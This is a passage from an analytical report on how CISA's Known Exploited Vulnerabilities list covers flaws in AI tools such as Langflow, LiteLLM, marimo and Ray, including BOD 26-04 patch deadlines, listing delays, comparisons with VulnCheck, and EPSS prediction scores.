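CISA uses evidence from decoy systems, known as honeypots. SecurityWeek quotes the agency as saying it buys threat-intelligence feeds that include honeypot detections. CISA's marimo record, as reproduced by GCVE, links to Sysdig's report of the first attack, which Sysdig saw on a honeypot. MLflow's entry followed a similar report. *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security company watchTowr recorded attempts on its honeypots within hours of the CVE's assignment on 17 August, and that CISA had listed the flaw by 20 August.

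CISA may have had other evidence in both cases. Real attackers did use the marimo flaw. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws* describes a Chinese-speaking group that exploited marimo by hand, along with Citrix NetScaler and Apache Tomcat, which are far more widely deployed.

The attack on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy could have qualified under these rules. The flaw had a CVE number and a fix, and the attacker used it to try to obtain cloud credentials, which is hard to mistake for research. Yet LMDeploy isn't on the list, and nothing in the published rules explains why. The LMDeploy flaw and the listed MLflow flaw are both SSRF, which only makes a server fetch an address, so CISA can't be strictly applying its requirement that malicious code run. Sysdig's reliability as a source can't be the reason either, since CISA listed marimo and cited Sysdig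 the day after the LMDeploy attack.

### What agencies have to do about a listed flaw

The list has legal force through binding operational directives, which US federal civilian agencies must follow. The directives don't cover national security systems or certain systems run by the military and intelligence agencies. Companies don't have to follow them, though CISA urges everyone to do so and many do.

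The directive BOD 22-01 created the list in November 2021 and set agencies a deadline for fixing each flaw on it. Tenable, which sells vulnerability-management software, reports in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) that the deadlines were 14 days for recent flaws and six months for old ones, but Goldstein and colleagues report 15 days for internet-facing systems and 25 for the rest. In practice, CISA's deadlines varied. A copy of the list from May 2025 shows that CISA allowed three weeks for a flaw in an Ivanti product, while marimo's entry a year later allowed two.

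On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced this system with BOD 26-04. The old directive had treated presence on the list as the main reason to hurry. In CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), it is one of four factors, each with two possible values:

- **Exposure:** whether strangers can reach the machine from a public network.
- **KEV status:** whether the flaw is on the list.
- **Automation:** whether an attacker can reliably automate every step, from finding targets to exploiting them.
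- **Technical impact:** whether the attacker gains total or only partial control.

*How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists all 16 combinations. The table below pairs them to show the difference a listing makes. "Next upgrade" means the fix can wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

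| Machine exposed? | Attack automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if not listed | Deadline if listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| yes | yes | partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| yes | no | total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| yes | no | partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| no | yes | total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| no | yes | partial | 60 days | 14 days |
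| no | no | total | next upgrade | 14 days |
| no | no | partial | next upgrade | 14 days |

A listing shortens the deadline in every row but the top one. That row covers the flaws that matter most for exposed AI servers, those that let a stranger take over the machine with a simple request. An agency has three days to fix such a flaw whether or not CISA has listed it, and a listing adds only the forensic check. (Tenable's guide says that every listed flaw giving total control falls in the three-day tier, but by CERT/CC's table an agency has 14 days if the machine isn't exposed and the attack can't be automated.)

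Popularity isn't one of the four factors. The automation factor comes closest to the attacker's cost, *c* in the profit calculation, because a fully automated attack costs little to repeat. The directive also drops the requirement to rank flaws by severity score, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

The forensic check is needed because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the recommended steps for agencies are to determine within two hours of a listing whether the check applies, save evidence from system memory within a day, and finish a report within three days. The check makes particular sense for a gateway such as LiteLLM, since keys stolen before the patch keep working until someone replaces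 them.

Most flaws should end up in the slower tiers. In a CISA trial at one large agency, according to Tenable, only 1% of cases fell into the three-day category and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. To place a flaw in the table, an agency must know whether attackers can automate its use and how much control it gives them. The directive says CISA publishes this information for every CVE, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found it for only 45.8% of CVEs in June. His employer, VulnCheck, sells a service that fills the gap, but the figure can be checked.

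Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for government use, is imposing matching rules on its providers from the same date, so a company selling an AI service to an agency may have to follow them too. FedRAMP's rules are stricter in one respect, because providers must assume that an exploit can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't.

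Despite the deadlines, organisations had fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon's 2026 breach report, as cited by Tenable. Those figures include organisations other than the federal agencies that the directive binds.

### The AI tools on the list

CISA's records are public, and several sites copy or track them. thrunt's *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability* reproduces the March 2026 entry. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, reported the July and August Langflow entries in *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) and *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers the 2 September entries, and 0dayNews' *KEV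 Change Log* covers those from November.

| Added | Tool | Kind of tool | CVE | Agency deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Langflow | agent builder | CVE-2025-3248 | – |
| 25 March 2026 | Langflow | agent builder | CVE-2026-33017 | 8 April |
| 23 April 2026 | marimo | notebook | CVE-2026-39987 | 7 May |
| May 2026 | LiteLLM | gateway | – | – |
| June 2026 | LiteLLM | gateway | – | – |
| early July 2026 | Langflow | agent builder | CVE-2026-55255 | – |
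| early August 2026 | Langflow | agent builder | CVE-2026-9198 | 7 August |
| 17 August 2026 | Ray | distributed-computing toolkit | CVE-2025-62593 | – |
| by 20 August 2026 | MLflow | model tracker | CVE-2026-64849 | – |
| 2 September 2026 | LiteLLM | gateway | CVE-2026-59822 | 16 September |
| 2 September 2026 | Kestra | workflow tool | CVE-2026-49869 | 5 September |
| 2 September 2026 | Starlette | web toolkit | CVE-2026-48710 | 16 September |
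| 9 November 2026 | GPUStack | cluster manager | CVE-2026-102895 | 12 November |
| 18 November 2026 | LiteLLM | gateway | CVE-2026-40217 | – |
| 23 November 2026 | MONAI Label | medical-image labelling | CVE-2026-133968 | – |

The table includes Kestra and Starlette because attackers reach AI systems through them, although neither is strictly an AI serving tool. Kestra runs many kinds of automated workflows, and Starlette is the web toolkit underneath vLLM and many other programs.

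These tools are a small but growing part of the list. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions from January to 27 November 2026, up from 224 in the same period of 2025. The table has 14 entries from that period of 2026, about 4% of the 324. They made up five of the 172 additions through the end of July (3%) and nine of the 152 after that (6%). These numbers are so small that a few more or fewer entries would change the trend.

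Judging by its deadlines, CISA appears to have begun using the new table before it became compulsory. Marimo's flaw, which CISA rates as automatable and as giving total control, had a two-week deadline in April, while GPUStack and Kestra got three days in the autumn.

The two-week deadline for LiteLLM's September entry is odd. For a listed flaw on an exposed server, the table gives 14 days only if attackers can't automate the attack and gain just partial control. But this attack worked with any login token, which a program can easily send. CISA may have reasoned that the damage depends on which tools the operator has connected to the gateway.

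### GPUStack, the closest thing to an inference server

GPUStack manages a group of GPU machines and runs models on them through vLLM or SGLang. *GPUStack-Lücke macht Angreifer zum Admin* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that, by default, GPUStack treated any request from its own machine as coming from the administrator. This flaw let a stranger gain administrator access by adding a header (a line of information sent with a web request) that falsely gave the machine's own address as the source.

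The other route worked without any forgery if the operator ran a proxy on the same machine, because every request from the internet then reached GPUStack through the proxy and appeared to be local. Ollama's founder recommends a proxy as a precaution, but with GPUStack it could have made every visitor an administrator unless the proxy itself checked who they were.

An intruder could then create permanent access keys, read the credentials for connected cloud accounts, and run code through a feature for adding custom inference engines. The flaw is in the layer that manages users and machines, not in vLLM or SGLang, which did the inference underneath.

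MONAI Label and Ray are also borderline cases. MONAI Label loads a model and answers requests, but only to suggest outlines on medical scans for a narrow audience of imaging specialists. Ray includes Ray Serve, which serves models, but Ray also does much else. If all three tools count as inference servers, the category has a few entries, but none for the programs that most people mean by the term.

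### Is any well-known inference server listed?

There is good evidence that the six leading inference servers are not on CISA's list. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* shows every vendor with a flaw on the list, plus a few vendors whose exploited flaws CISA hasn't listed. It has no entry for vLLM, SGLang, Ollama, llama.cpp or LMDeploy, or for Nvidia, which makes Triton.

The tracker covers more than CISA's list, so it is better evidence that a product is not on the list than that it is. For example, the tracker includes the workflow-tool makers n8n and Windmill Labs, but that alone doesn't establish that CISA has listed them.

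A flaw can also be filed under an unexpected name. ThaiCERT, for example, described Langflow as an IBM product. The tracker's snapshot is from the last week of November, so it may not include all ten flaws that CISA added on 25 November. The next three batches, up to 3 December, had no AI serving tools. According to Networks Asia's *CISA*, they covered GeoServer, Drupal, Rejetto HFS, TYPO3 and an Acronis backup plugin.

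### Stars and type of tool

Star counts allow a rough comparison of nine projects. The counts for vLLM and llama.cpp are from 2025, and the rest are from 2026.

| Project | GitHub stars | Kind of tool | On the KEV list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | over 145,000 | agent builder | yes |
| Ollama | over 100,000 | inference server | no |
| llama.cpp | 76,157 | inference server | no |
| vLLM | 40,876 | inference server | no |
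| LiteLLM | over 22,000 | gateway | yes |
| marimo | about 20,000 | notebook | yes |
| LMCache | 10,766 | cache for inference servers | no |
| LMDeploy | 7,798 | inference server | no |
| PraisonAI | about 7,100 | agent framework | no |

Among the 18 possible pairs of one listed and one unlisted project, the listed project has more stars in 12. That is a slight advantage, and an advantage at least that large would occur about 27% of the time even if stars were unrelated to listing. LiteLLM has as many entries on the list as Langflow but far fewer stars.

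Download counts might predict which projects are listed better than GitHub stars do. LiteLLM's downloads are very high, and watchTowr reports more than 60 million a month for MLflow. But we can't test this without comparable figures for the unlisted projects.

The type of tool separates listed from unlisted projects somewhat more clearly. All three listed projects are among the five that aren't inference servers. Chance would produce that result about 12% of the time, or 6% if SGLang and Triton are added to the unlisted servers. This is still weak evidence. Researchers wrote about many of these projects because someone had attacked them, and anyone who sorts them into types today already knows which ones CISA listed.

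The pattern is similar in a set of tools chosen before most of the listings. Hou and colleagues picked 15 tools for their April 2025 search, including seven that run models on the operator's own hardware, and only Ray among those seven is on CISA's list. The chat pages Open WebUI and NextChat aren't on it either, although each had more than 25,000 exposed services, so inference servers aren't the only AI tools missing from the list.

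Most of the listed tools hold valuable credentials or run code for their users. LiteLLM stores keys, marimo and Langflow exist to run code, and MLflow's flaw gave attackers a way to reach cloud credentials. When a login check fails in a program like these, an intruder often needs no other flaw to take the credentials or run code. An inference server mostly returns text, and many of vLLM's recent flaws only let an attacker crash it. This difference can't fully explain which tools are on the list, because vLLM and SGLang have both had flaws that let strangers run code.

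Ollama may be missing from CISA's list because attackers don't need a software flaw to use a server that has no password, and the list covers flaws rather than careless configurations. CISA could in theory list Ollama's lack of a login, since GitLab's database treats it as a vulnerability, but Ollama's maintainers don't regard it as something to fix.

### How many entries should inference servers have?

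CISA lists so few flaws of any kind that the absence of inference servers is less surprising. KBY found that 231 of the flaws added to the list in 2026 had CVE numbers from that year. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published by 9 November, so about one in 400 of the year's flaws had reached the list.

vLLM, SGLang, Ollama, llama.cpp and LMDeploy had at least 97 known flaws between them in the 2026 counts. At one in 400, the expected number of listings is about 0.24, and the chance of having none at all is almost 80%. Flaws in network servers should reach the list more often than the average flaw. But even if the rate were 2%, eight times as high, there would still be a 14% chance of no entries.

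So the gap between inference servers and other AI tools could be partly luck. Testing this would require counting the known flaws in Langflow, LiteLLM and marimo in the same way. If those tools have hundreds, they may be on the list because people have found so many flaws in them. If they have only a few dozen, a far larger share of their flaws reaches the list than of inference servers' flaws, and the type of tool would be a much stronger explanation.

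## How much exploitation does the list miss?

CISA's KEV list has about a third as many flaws as VulnCheck's. In August 2026, CISA's list had half of the Langflow flaws that VulnCheck counted as exploited. It misses more than these comparisons show, by an unknown amount, because no list includes flaws exploited only in attacks that nobody noticed.

### CISA's share of the known cases

In February 2026, CISA's list had 1,513 CVEs and VulnCheck's had 4,599, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026). VulnCheck's list includes every CISA entry, so CISA's covered 33% of it. By 25 November, CISA's list had 1,805 entries, according to *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, a comparison by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-emergency centre. VulnCheck added 495 flaws in the first half of the year. At that pace, its list would have had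 about 5,400 by late November, and CISA's share would still have been about a third.

VulnCheck also covers far more products. In 2025 it added 884 flaws from 518 vendors, while CISA added 245 from 99 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*).

CISA lists an even smaller share of the recent flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use on its own decoys, which run real vulnerable software. Garrity counted 61 such flaws among those first exploited in the first half of 2026, and CISA had listed 12 of them. In November 2025, VulnCheck (2025) reported detecting attacks on more than 500 CVEs of all ages, and CISA had listed a little under half of those. It had had more time to list the older ones. VulnCheck sells intelligence about exploited flaws, so it benefits from gaps in CISA's list, but anyone can check whether a given CVE is on it.

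### Why nobody has a full count

EPSS researchers found 12,243 CVEs with observed exploitation from 2016 to 2022, or 6.4% of those published. The count is more than twice the number on VulnCheck's list in February 2026, and the share is several times the base rate of about 1% for recent flaws. The share is higher partly because the EPSS data cover more than six years, which gave attackers longer to use each flaw.

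The EPSS researchers also accept weaker evidence. Akhoundali and colleagues explain that EPSS relies partly on honeypots, which are decoy systems, and on rules that security devices use to detect attacks in network traffic. A match means that someone sent traffic resembling an attack. The sender may have been a researcher, and the target may not have been running the software. CISA tries to exclude scanning and research, while VulnCheck collects public reports of exploitation and adds what it sees on its own honeypots.

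Even the distinction between an attempted and a successful attack depends on who labels it. On 17 September, CIRCL had 2,560 flaws labelled as successfully exploited and 73 as only attempted. By 25 November, it had 1,491 labelled as successful and 1,587 as attempted. The comparison had gained only 453 flaws in between, so most of the change must have come from relabelling.

Ecologists estimate how many animals they haven't seen by comparing two independent counts, and the same method could work for exploited flaws. If two observers find *a* and *b* flaws, with *m* in common, the total is roughly *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. For example, if they find 1,000 and 500 flaws, with 250 in common, the estimated total is 2,000.

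But VulnCheck's list contains all of CISA's, so *m* equals *a* and the formula returns the length of VulnCheck's list, as if VulnCheck had missed nothing. Copying is common among the other lists too. CIRCL found that 44% of the flaws on more than one list had the same listing date, often because one list mirrors another. Even lists compiled separately can miss the same flaws. If two companies watch mainly well-known products, their lists will overlap more than independent ones would, and the formula's total will be too low.

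VulnCheck's new decoys provide a partial check on how much exploitation public reports miss. By November 2025, VulnCheck had seen attackers use 231 of the flaws on its list against the decoys, and 20 of those (9%) had no earlier public report of exploitation. Public reports probably miss a larger share for little-known products, because VulnCheck presumably runs decoys of software it expects attackers to target.

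### How long a listing takes

When the list had about 730 entries, SecurityWeek's *CISA Clarifies Criteria for Adding Vulnerabilities to ‘Must Patch’ List* reported CISA's statement that it updates the list within 24 hours of exploitation evidence. The 24 hours presumably start when CISA has evidence it trusts, which can be long after the first attack, and operators are exposed until then.

The table shows AI tools for which both dates are available. The Langflow dates come mostly from Reiter and colleagues, who give the day VulnCheck listed each flaw. The first attack may have been earlier, so the actual waits may be longer.

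| Flaw | First dated sign of exploitation | Listed by CISA | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 (VulnCheck's list) | 4 August 2026 | none |
| MLflow CVE-2026-64849 | about 17 August 2026 (decoy) | by 20 August 2026 | up to 3 days |
| Langflow CVE-2026-33017 | 18 March 2026 (decoy) | 25 March 2026 | 7 days |
| Langflow CVE-2026-55255 | 26 June 2026 (VulnCheck's list) | 7 July 2026 | 11 days |
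| marimo CVE-2026-39987 | 9 April 2026 (decoy) | 23 April 2026 | 14 days |
| Langflow CVE-2025-3248 | 12 April 2025 (VulnCheck's list) | 5 May 2025 | 23 days |
| Langflow CVE-2025-34291 | 23 January 2026 (VulnCheck's list) | 21 May 2026 | 118 days |
| Langflow CVE-2026-0770 | 14 February 2026 (VulnCheck's list) | 21 July 2026 | 157 days |

The median wait is about 12 days. Akhoundali and colleagues note that CISA updates the list by hand and almost always on US working days, which can add two or three days. That doesn't explain waits of several weeks or months.

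Counting only listed flaws also makes CISA look faster than it is, because it leaves out those still waiting to be listed. Reiter and colleagues' table has 12 exploited Langflow flaws. CISA had listed six of them, after a median wait of 17 days. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to include patients who are still alive when a study ends, can also include the six unlisted flaws. It gives a median wait of about four months. This figure is rough because it comes from 12 flaws in one product, but it is closer to what an operator waiting for CISA would have experienced.

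VulnCheck can be slow too. On 20 May, an intruder used CVE-2026-5027, a flaw in Langflow, to open a session on one of VulnCheck's own decoys. VulnCheck didn't investigate the machine or list the flaw until 8 June, 19 days later.

### ShadowRay

Ray's CVE-2023-48022 has been under attack since 2023, and CISA doesn't appear to have listed it. Ray runs whatever code users submit as jobs over a network, and the affected versions don't require a login. TechTarget reports that Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disclosed five vulnerabilities in November 2023 and fixed four, but called this one a feature. Anyscale says people should run Ray only inside a strictly controlled network.

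Attackers had already found servers outside such networks. *ShadowRay*, published by MITRE, the non-profit that administers the CVE system, dates the first activity to September 2023, about two months before the CVE record appeared. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described break-ins worldwide. Anyscale said at the time that it had received no reports of exploitation.

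VulnCheck listed the flaw on 26 March 2024, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023). Three days later CISA added an assessment to the CVE record, which MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) reproduces. CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control, but rated exploitation only as proof of concept. That rating was still in the record in May 2026.

By then there had been a second wave of attacks. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a different group that used Ray servers to mine cryptocurrency and may have started in September 2024. Rival groups were removing each other's miners from the same machines. Their count of more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers is hard to accept, because some were honeypots and Censys had found only 164,088 addresses for its whole group of AI-related products a month earlier, though that group may not have included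 Ray. The break-ins are better documented, since Oligo could read the attackers' commands in the job histories of compromised servers.

OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still marked the flaw as disputed in August 2026. CISA listed a different Ray flaw that month, CVE-2025-62593. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, explains that it lets an attacker reach Ray through a user's web browser and affects versions before 2.52.0. Operators can fix this flaw by upgrading, but Lumelsky and Elbaz say no version fixes the older one.

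The missing patch is therefore a likely reason for the omission, although CISA's rules accept a mitigation where no patch exists and don't exclude disputed CVEs. Operators can mitigate the risk by keeping Ray off the internet and, since version 2.52.0, by turning on token authentication.

For federal agencies the omission may soon matter less, because BOD 26-04 gives them three days to deal with a flaw like this on an exposed machine even if CISA hasn't listed it. But an agency first has to know the flaw is there, and Oligo found that, because of the dispute, most static scanning tools didn't report it.

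### Other reasons an attack goes unlisted

**A flaw needs a CVE number to go on CISA's list.** VulnCheck issued the numbers for 34 of the 495 exploited flaws it added to its own list in the first half of 2026, and without them CISA could not have listed any of the 34. CISA can list a flaw before its CVE record is published, and CIRCL counts 62 entries where it did. For Marimo, GCVE's copy of the record shows that GitHub had reserved the number almost a day before the advisory. CISA could therefore have listed the flaw on the night of the first attack if it had known about it, even though the record was not published until hours later.

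Slow maintainers can leave a flaw unpatched for months. The Stack's *Langflow instances are getting exploited again* (2026) reports that Langflow's maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix CVE-2026-5027. But the lack of a patch can't explain why CISA still hadn't listed the flaw a week after the first report of exploitation, because a fixed version was available by then.

CISA's list misses abuse that requires no vulnerability, such as strangers using an open Ollama server. VulnCheck's longer list misses it too, because it also consists of CVEs. Ray is a borderline case, since it has a CVE but the attackers, as Lumelsky and Elbaz put it, "just used Ray's features as designed".

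Someone has to notice an attack before anyone can list the flaw. Garrity found that Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that specialise in WordPress security, were the first to report 90 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. CISA was first for 19. Garrity also links the rise in exploited CVEs since 2024 to such companies assigning many more CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plugins. A plugin with few users can therefore be listed because someone is paid to watch it.

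Apart from Sysdig, which ran an LMDeploy decoy, nobody seems to be watching for attacks on little-known inference servers. The absence of SGLang and LMDeploy from CISA's list is therefore very weak evidence that attackers aren't using their flaws.

**Federal priorities.** CISA created the list through *BOD 22-01*, a directive that describes the listed flaws as ones that "carry significant risk to the federal enterprise". Garrity says that most of CISA's 2025 additions affected products common across federal agencies. CISA's published criteria don't require a product to be common in agencies, though, and the list includes MONAI Label, which has a very narrow audience. LMDeploy may be missing because few agencies run it, but CISA hasn't given a reason.

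SecurityWeek quotes CISA as saying that if it doesn't consider a report completely accurate, it leaves the flaw off the list, makes an internal note and waits for more evidence. A flaw could therefore stay off the list indefinitely if only one company's decoys recorded attacks on it.

### AI tools on the VulnCheck and European lists

VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, and attackers used ten of them against its own decoy systems. In those months, CISA added at least five flaws in AI serving tools to its list: two in Langflow, two in LiteLLM and one in marimo. The comparison is rough because VulnCheck's category is broader, but CISA probably listed well under half of the flaws VulnCheck counted.

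The comparison is exact for Langflow, with 12 flaws on VulnCheck's list and six on CISA's. CISA's six include two from May and July 2026 that are missing from the earlier table of its AI entries. The more than 15,000 successful attempts on VulnCheck's Langflow decoys used three flaws, two of which were not on CISA's list in August. Attackers had also been using those two against real installations, one of them since May.

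The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also keeps a list, based on reports from national computer-emergency teams. It is still small, with 91 entries on 25 November, up from 50 in mid-September. CIRCL doesn't break the entries down by product. If AI serving tools made up the same share as they did of CISA's additions in 2026, about 5%, ENISA's list would include four or five.

Torres (2026) reports in *LiteLLM LiteLLM* that on 26 November VulnCheck listed two LiteLLM flaws as exploited, and that neither CISA nor ENISA had done so when he checked in early December. An attacker needs a login to exploit at least one of the flaws. Torres relies on VulnCheck's reading of public reports and hasn't confirmed the attacks.

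A fourth count is less complete than its size suggests. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality*, by the security-monitoring company Expel, covers more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs and reports evidence of exploitation for 4.2%. But that evidence includes demonstration code and EPSS scores, which don't show that anyone was attacked. For nine of the ten tools it examines closely, it reports exactly three exploited flaws, the same number it describes in detail, so these figures look like selected examples rather than full totals. For the tenth, Langflow, it reports the six flaws on CISA's list.

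Expel's totals of known flaws are more useful, because they help show whether inference servers are missing from CISA's list by chance. In August 2026 Expel was tracking 121 known flaws (CVEs) in Langflow, 35 in LiteLLM and 30 in Ollama. By then CISA had listed six of Langflow's and two of LiteLLM's, about 5% of the two tools' combined total. If CISA listed flaws in inference servers at the same rate, there would be a 21% chance that none of Ollama's 30 was on the list. There would be a less than 1% chance that the list included none of the 97 or more known flaws in vLLM, SGLang, Ollama, llama.cpp and LMDeploy combined.

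A flaw in an inference server seems less likely to reach the list than one in Langflow or LiteLLM. The comparison is biased because its expected rate comes from two tools already known to be on the list. Also, many of vLLM's flaws only let an attacker crash the server.

### What the US vulnerability database stopped doing

Since April 2026, whether a flaw is on CISA's list has also affected how much information the US government publishes about it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies CVE records and adds details such as severity scores and standard product names. NIST calls adding these details enrichment. Scanners can use the product names to match a flaw to the software on a machine.

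NIST used to try to enrich every CVE. Under a rule that took effect on 15 April, it concentrates on flaws on CISA's list, flaws in software federal agencies use, and flaws in software the government has defined as critical. SecurityWeek reports that NIST aims to enrich flaws on CISA's list within a day, and attributes the change to a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), NIST enriched about 42,000 CVEs in 2025 and said it couldn't keep up.

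A little-known inference server is unlikely to be in the second or third group, so its flaws may depend on a CISA listing for enrichment. The lack of a listing could then make a later one less likely. Some scanners won't find vulnerable copies if the flaw's record has no standard product name. Operators are then less likely to update the software or to suspect the flaw after a break-in, so CISA gets less of the evidence it needs for a listing. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

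Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* warns that organisations whose scanning relies on the NVD's product names will suffer. Tenable sells an alternative, but organisations do rely on those names. GitHub's advisories can fill part of the gap because they usually include a package name, the affected versions and a severity score. Marimo's record had all three from GitHub before NIST added its own score and product name. An operator whose scanner reads GitHub's data directly would lose little from the NVD's cutbacks.

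In Expel's data, scanner coverage varies widely between tools. Expel checked whether Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 had published tests for each tool's most prominent flaws. Coverage was 100% for Langflow and Ollama, 78% for LiteLLM, 33% for Flowise and 22% for Hugging Face's software. A CISA listing may encourage vendors to write tests, since all six Langflow flaws were listed, but the three Ollama flaws had full coverage without being listed. Some of the figures are too low because Expel counted only one family of Tenable's tests. Expel also has no earlier figures to show whether NIST's decision affected coverage.

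### The case for a short list

CISA's guidance describes the list as a message to prioritize flaws that are "causing immediate harm based on adversary activity", not as a complete record. Each entry sets a deadline for every federal civilian agency that runs the product, so a mistaken entry would waste many people's time.

Agencies' workload is already rising. CISA added fewer than five flaws a week in 2025, but in the 30 days to 3 December 2026 it added 44, or about ten a week, according to 0dayNews' *Free KEV & CVE API*. If CISA had listed as many flaws as VulnCheck in 2025, agencies would have received 17 a week, many of them for products they don't run. Organisations were already failing to fully fix most listed flaws, so a list three times as long might have slowed fixes for the most dangerous ones.

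SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA’s KEV Catalog Initiative* reports CISA's finding that the list helped federal agencies fix flaws significantly faster. CISA was assessing its own programme and had no comparison group of agencies without the list. Still, the list is easier to enforce than a longer one without deadlines would be.

This argument applies to organisations that use the list to decide what to fix first. runZero's *KEVology* points out that many organisations outside the federal rules it was made for now use it as a general signal of what matters. Federal agencies also have the new directive's deadlines for unlisted flaws. A company that relies only on the list has no such deadlines, and in August it would still have been waiting for half of Langflow's exploited flaws to be added.

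## Do prediction scores and exploit popularity do better?

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is usually better than severity scores at identifying flaws that attackers will use. But it gave operators little or no warning of the first attacks on marimo, LMDeploy and LiteLLM. A newer method counts how many people take an interest in published exploit code, so it can't help when attackers write their own.

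### How EPSS works out a score

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes daily EPSS estimates of the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues describe how they built the third version of EPSS.

The developers started with attack records from Fortinet, AlienVault, Shadowserver and GreyNoise, which run sensors around the world. Most of these sensors rely on signatures, which are rules for recognising an attack on a particular flaw. For each CVE and each day, the developers recorded a one if any sensor detected an attempt, successful or not, and a zero if none did.

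The model then used 1,477 facts about each CVE, including the flaw's age, type and severity, words from its description, mentions on Twitter, whether exploit code was public, and whether the flaw was on CISA's list. The model is a sequence of decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it.

Jacobs and colleagues suspected that attacks follow market share or install base, so they used the vendor as a proxy for popularity and gave the model an input for each of about 1,000 vendors. They left out vendors with fewer than ten CVEs because including them didn't improve the results. LMDeploy, with about six known flaws, would probably have fallen below that cutoff.

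In a test on data from December 2022, the developers set a threshold that selected 3.5% of all published CVEs. Sensors recorded exploitation attempts on 78.5% of the selected flaws over the next 30 days, and the selection included 67.8% of all flaws with recorded attempts. CISA's list included only 5.9%, since it had fewer than 900 entries and the sensors recorded attempts on almost 8,000 flaws that month.

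### Attacks that the sensors can't recognise

A signature-based sensor can report an attack on a flaw only if someone has written a signature for that flaw. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see other attacks. Security companies presumably write signatures first for products that many of their customers run, so attacks on a rare inference server may go unrecorded. The training data would then show no attacks on a flaw that attackers were using, and the model would tend to give similar flaws low scores.

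Suppose attackers use 10% of the flaws in little-known AI tools within a month, but sensors can recognise attacks on only one in five of those flaws. The sensors would record a rate of 2%, and a model that fitted their records perfectly would give these flaws an average score of 2%. Comparing the scores with the same records would not reveal the error. The developers' comparison, which found a close match between predicted and recorded attack rates, has this weakness.

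Any new flaw also starts with few mentions, usually no public exploit code, and no history of attacks. A well-known vendor's record can still raise the score. But a flaw in a rare product won't necessarily score low, because the model also uses severity and whether a remote attacker can run code.

The fourth version of EPSS, released in March 2025, may have helped little-known products slightly. It can take severity scores and product names from other organisations when the US vulnerability database lacks them, according to *Introducing EPSS Version 4* by Empirical Security, the company that now supports the system's development. This matters more now that NIST has stopped trying to add these details to every CVE.

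### Scores before and after three attacks

The site cvelogic tracks EPSS scores, but its pages on these three flaws show only scores since 22 May 2026. The last column gives later scores, including undated ones from GCVE for marimo and from Exploit Intel for LiteLLM.

| Flaw | First attempt | CVE published | Score on 22 May | Last dated score before version 5 | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
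| marimo CVE-2026-39987 | 9 April | 9 April, hours later | 82.2% | 80.7% (4 June) | 95.6% |
| LMDeploy CVE-2026-33626 | 22 April | 20 April | 8.7% | 8.0% (14 June) | 45.3% (15 June) |
| LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 | 25 or 26 April | 8 May | 54.3% | 62.6% (9 June) | 93.1% |

EPSS scores only published CVEs, so the marimo and LiteLLM flaws could not have had scores when the first attacks began. The gap was especially long for LiteLLM. MITRE's record shows that GitHub reserved the CVE number on 25 April but didn't publish the record until 8 May. runZero's *Latest LiteLLM vulnerabilities* (2026) noted on 27 April that the number was still only reserved. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) reported the attacks on 29 April, nine days before EPSS could score the flaw.

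LMDeploy's CVE record came out more than a day before the first attack, but vuln.today found no EPSS score for the CVE on 20 April. Its page gives an undated score of 0.0%, which may stand for a missing value.

The first scores for the other two flaws also seem to have been low. vuln.today showed 0.1% for the LiteLLM flaw, although by 10 May the security company SIRP showed it in the top 3% of all CVEs. stack.watch's *Marimo &lt;0.23.0 PreAuth RCE via /terminal/ws WebSocket* showed 2.7% for the marimo flaw. Both pages already mentioned CISA's listing, but either may have been showing an old score.

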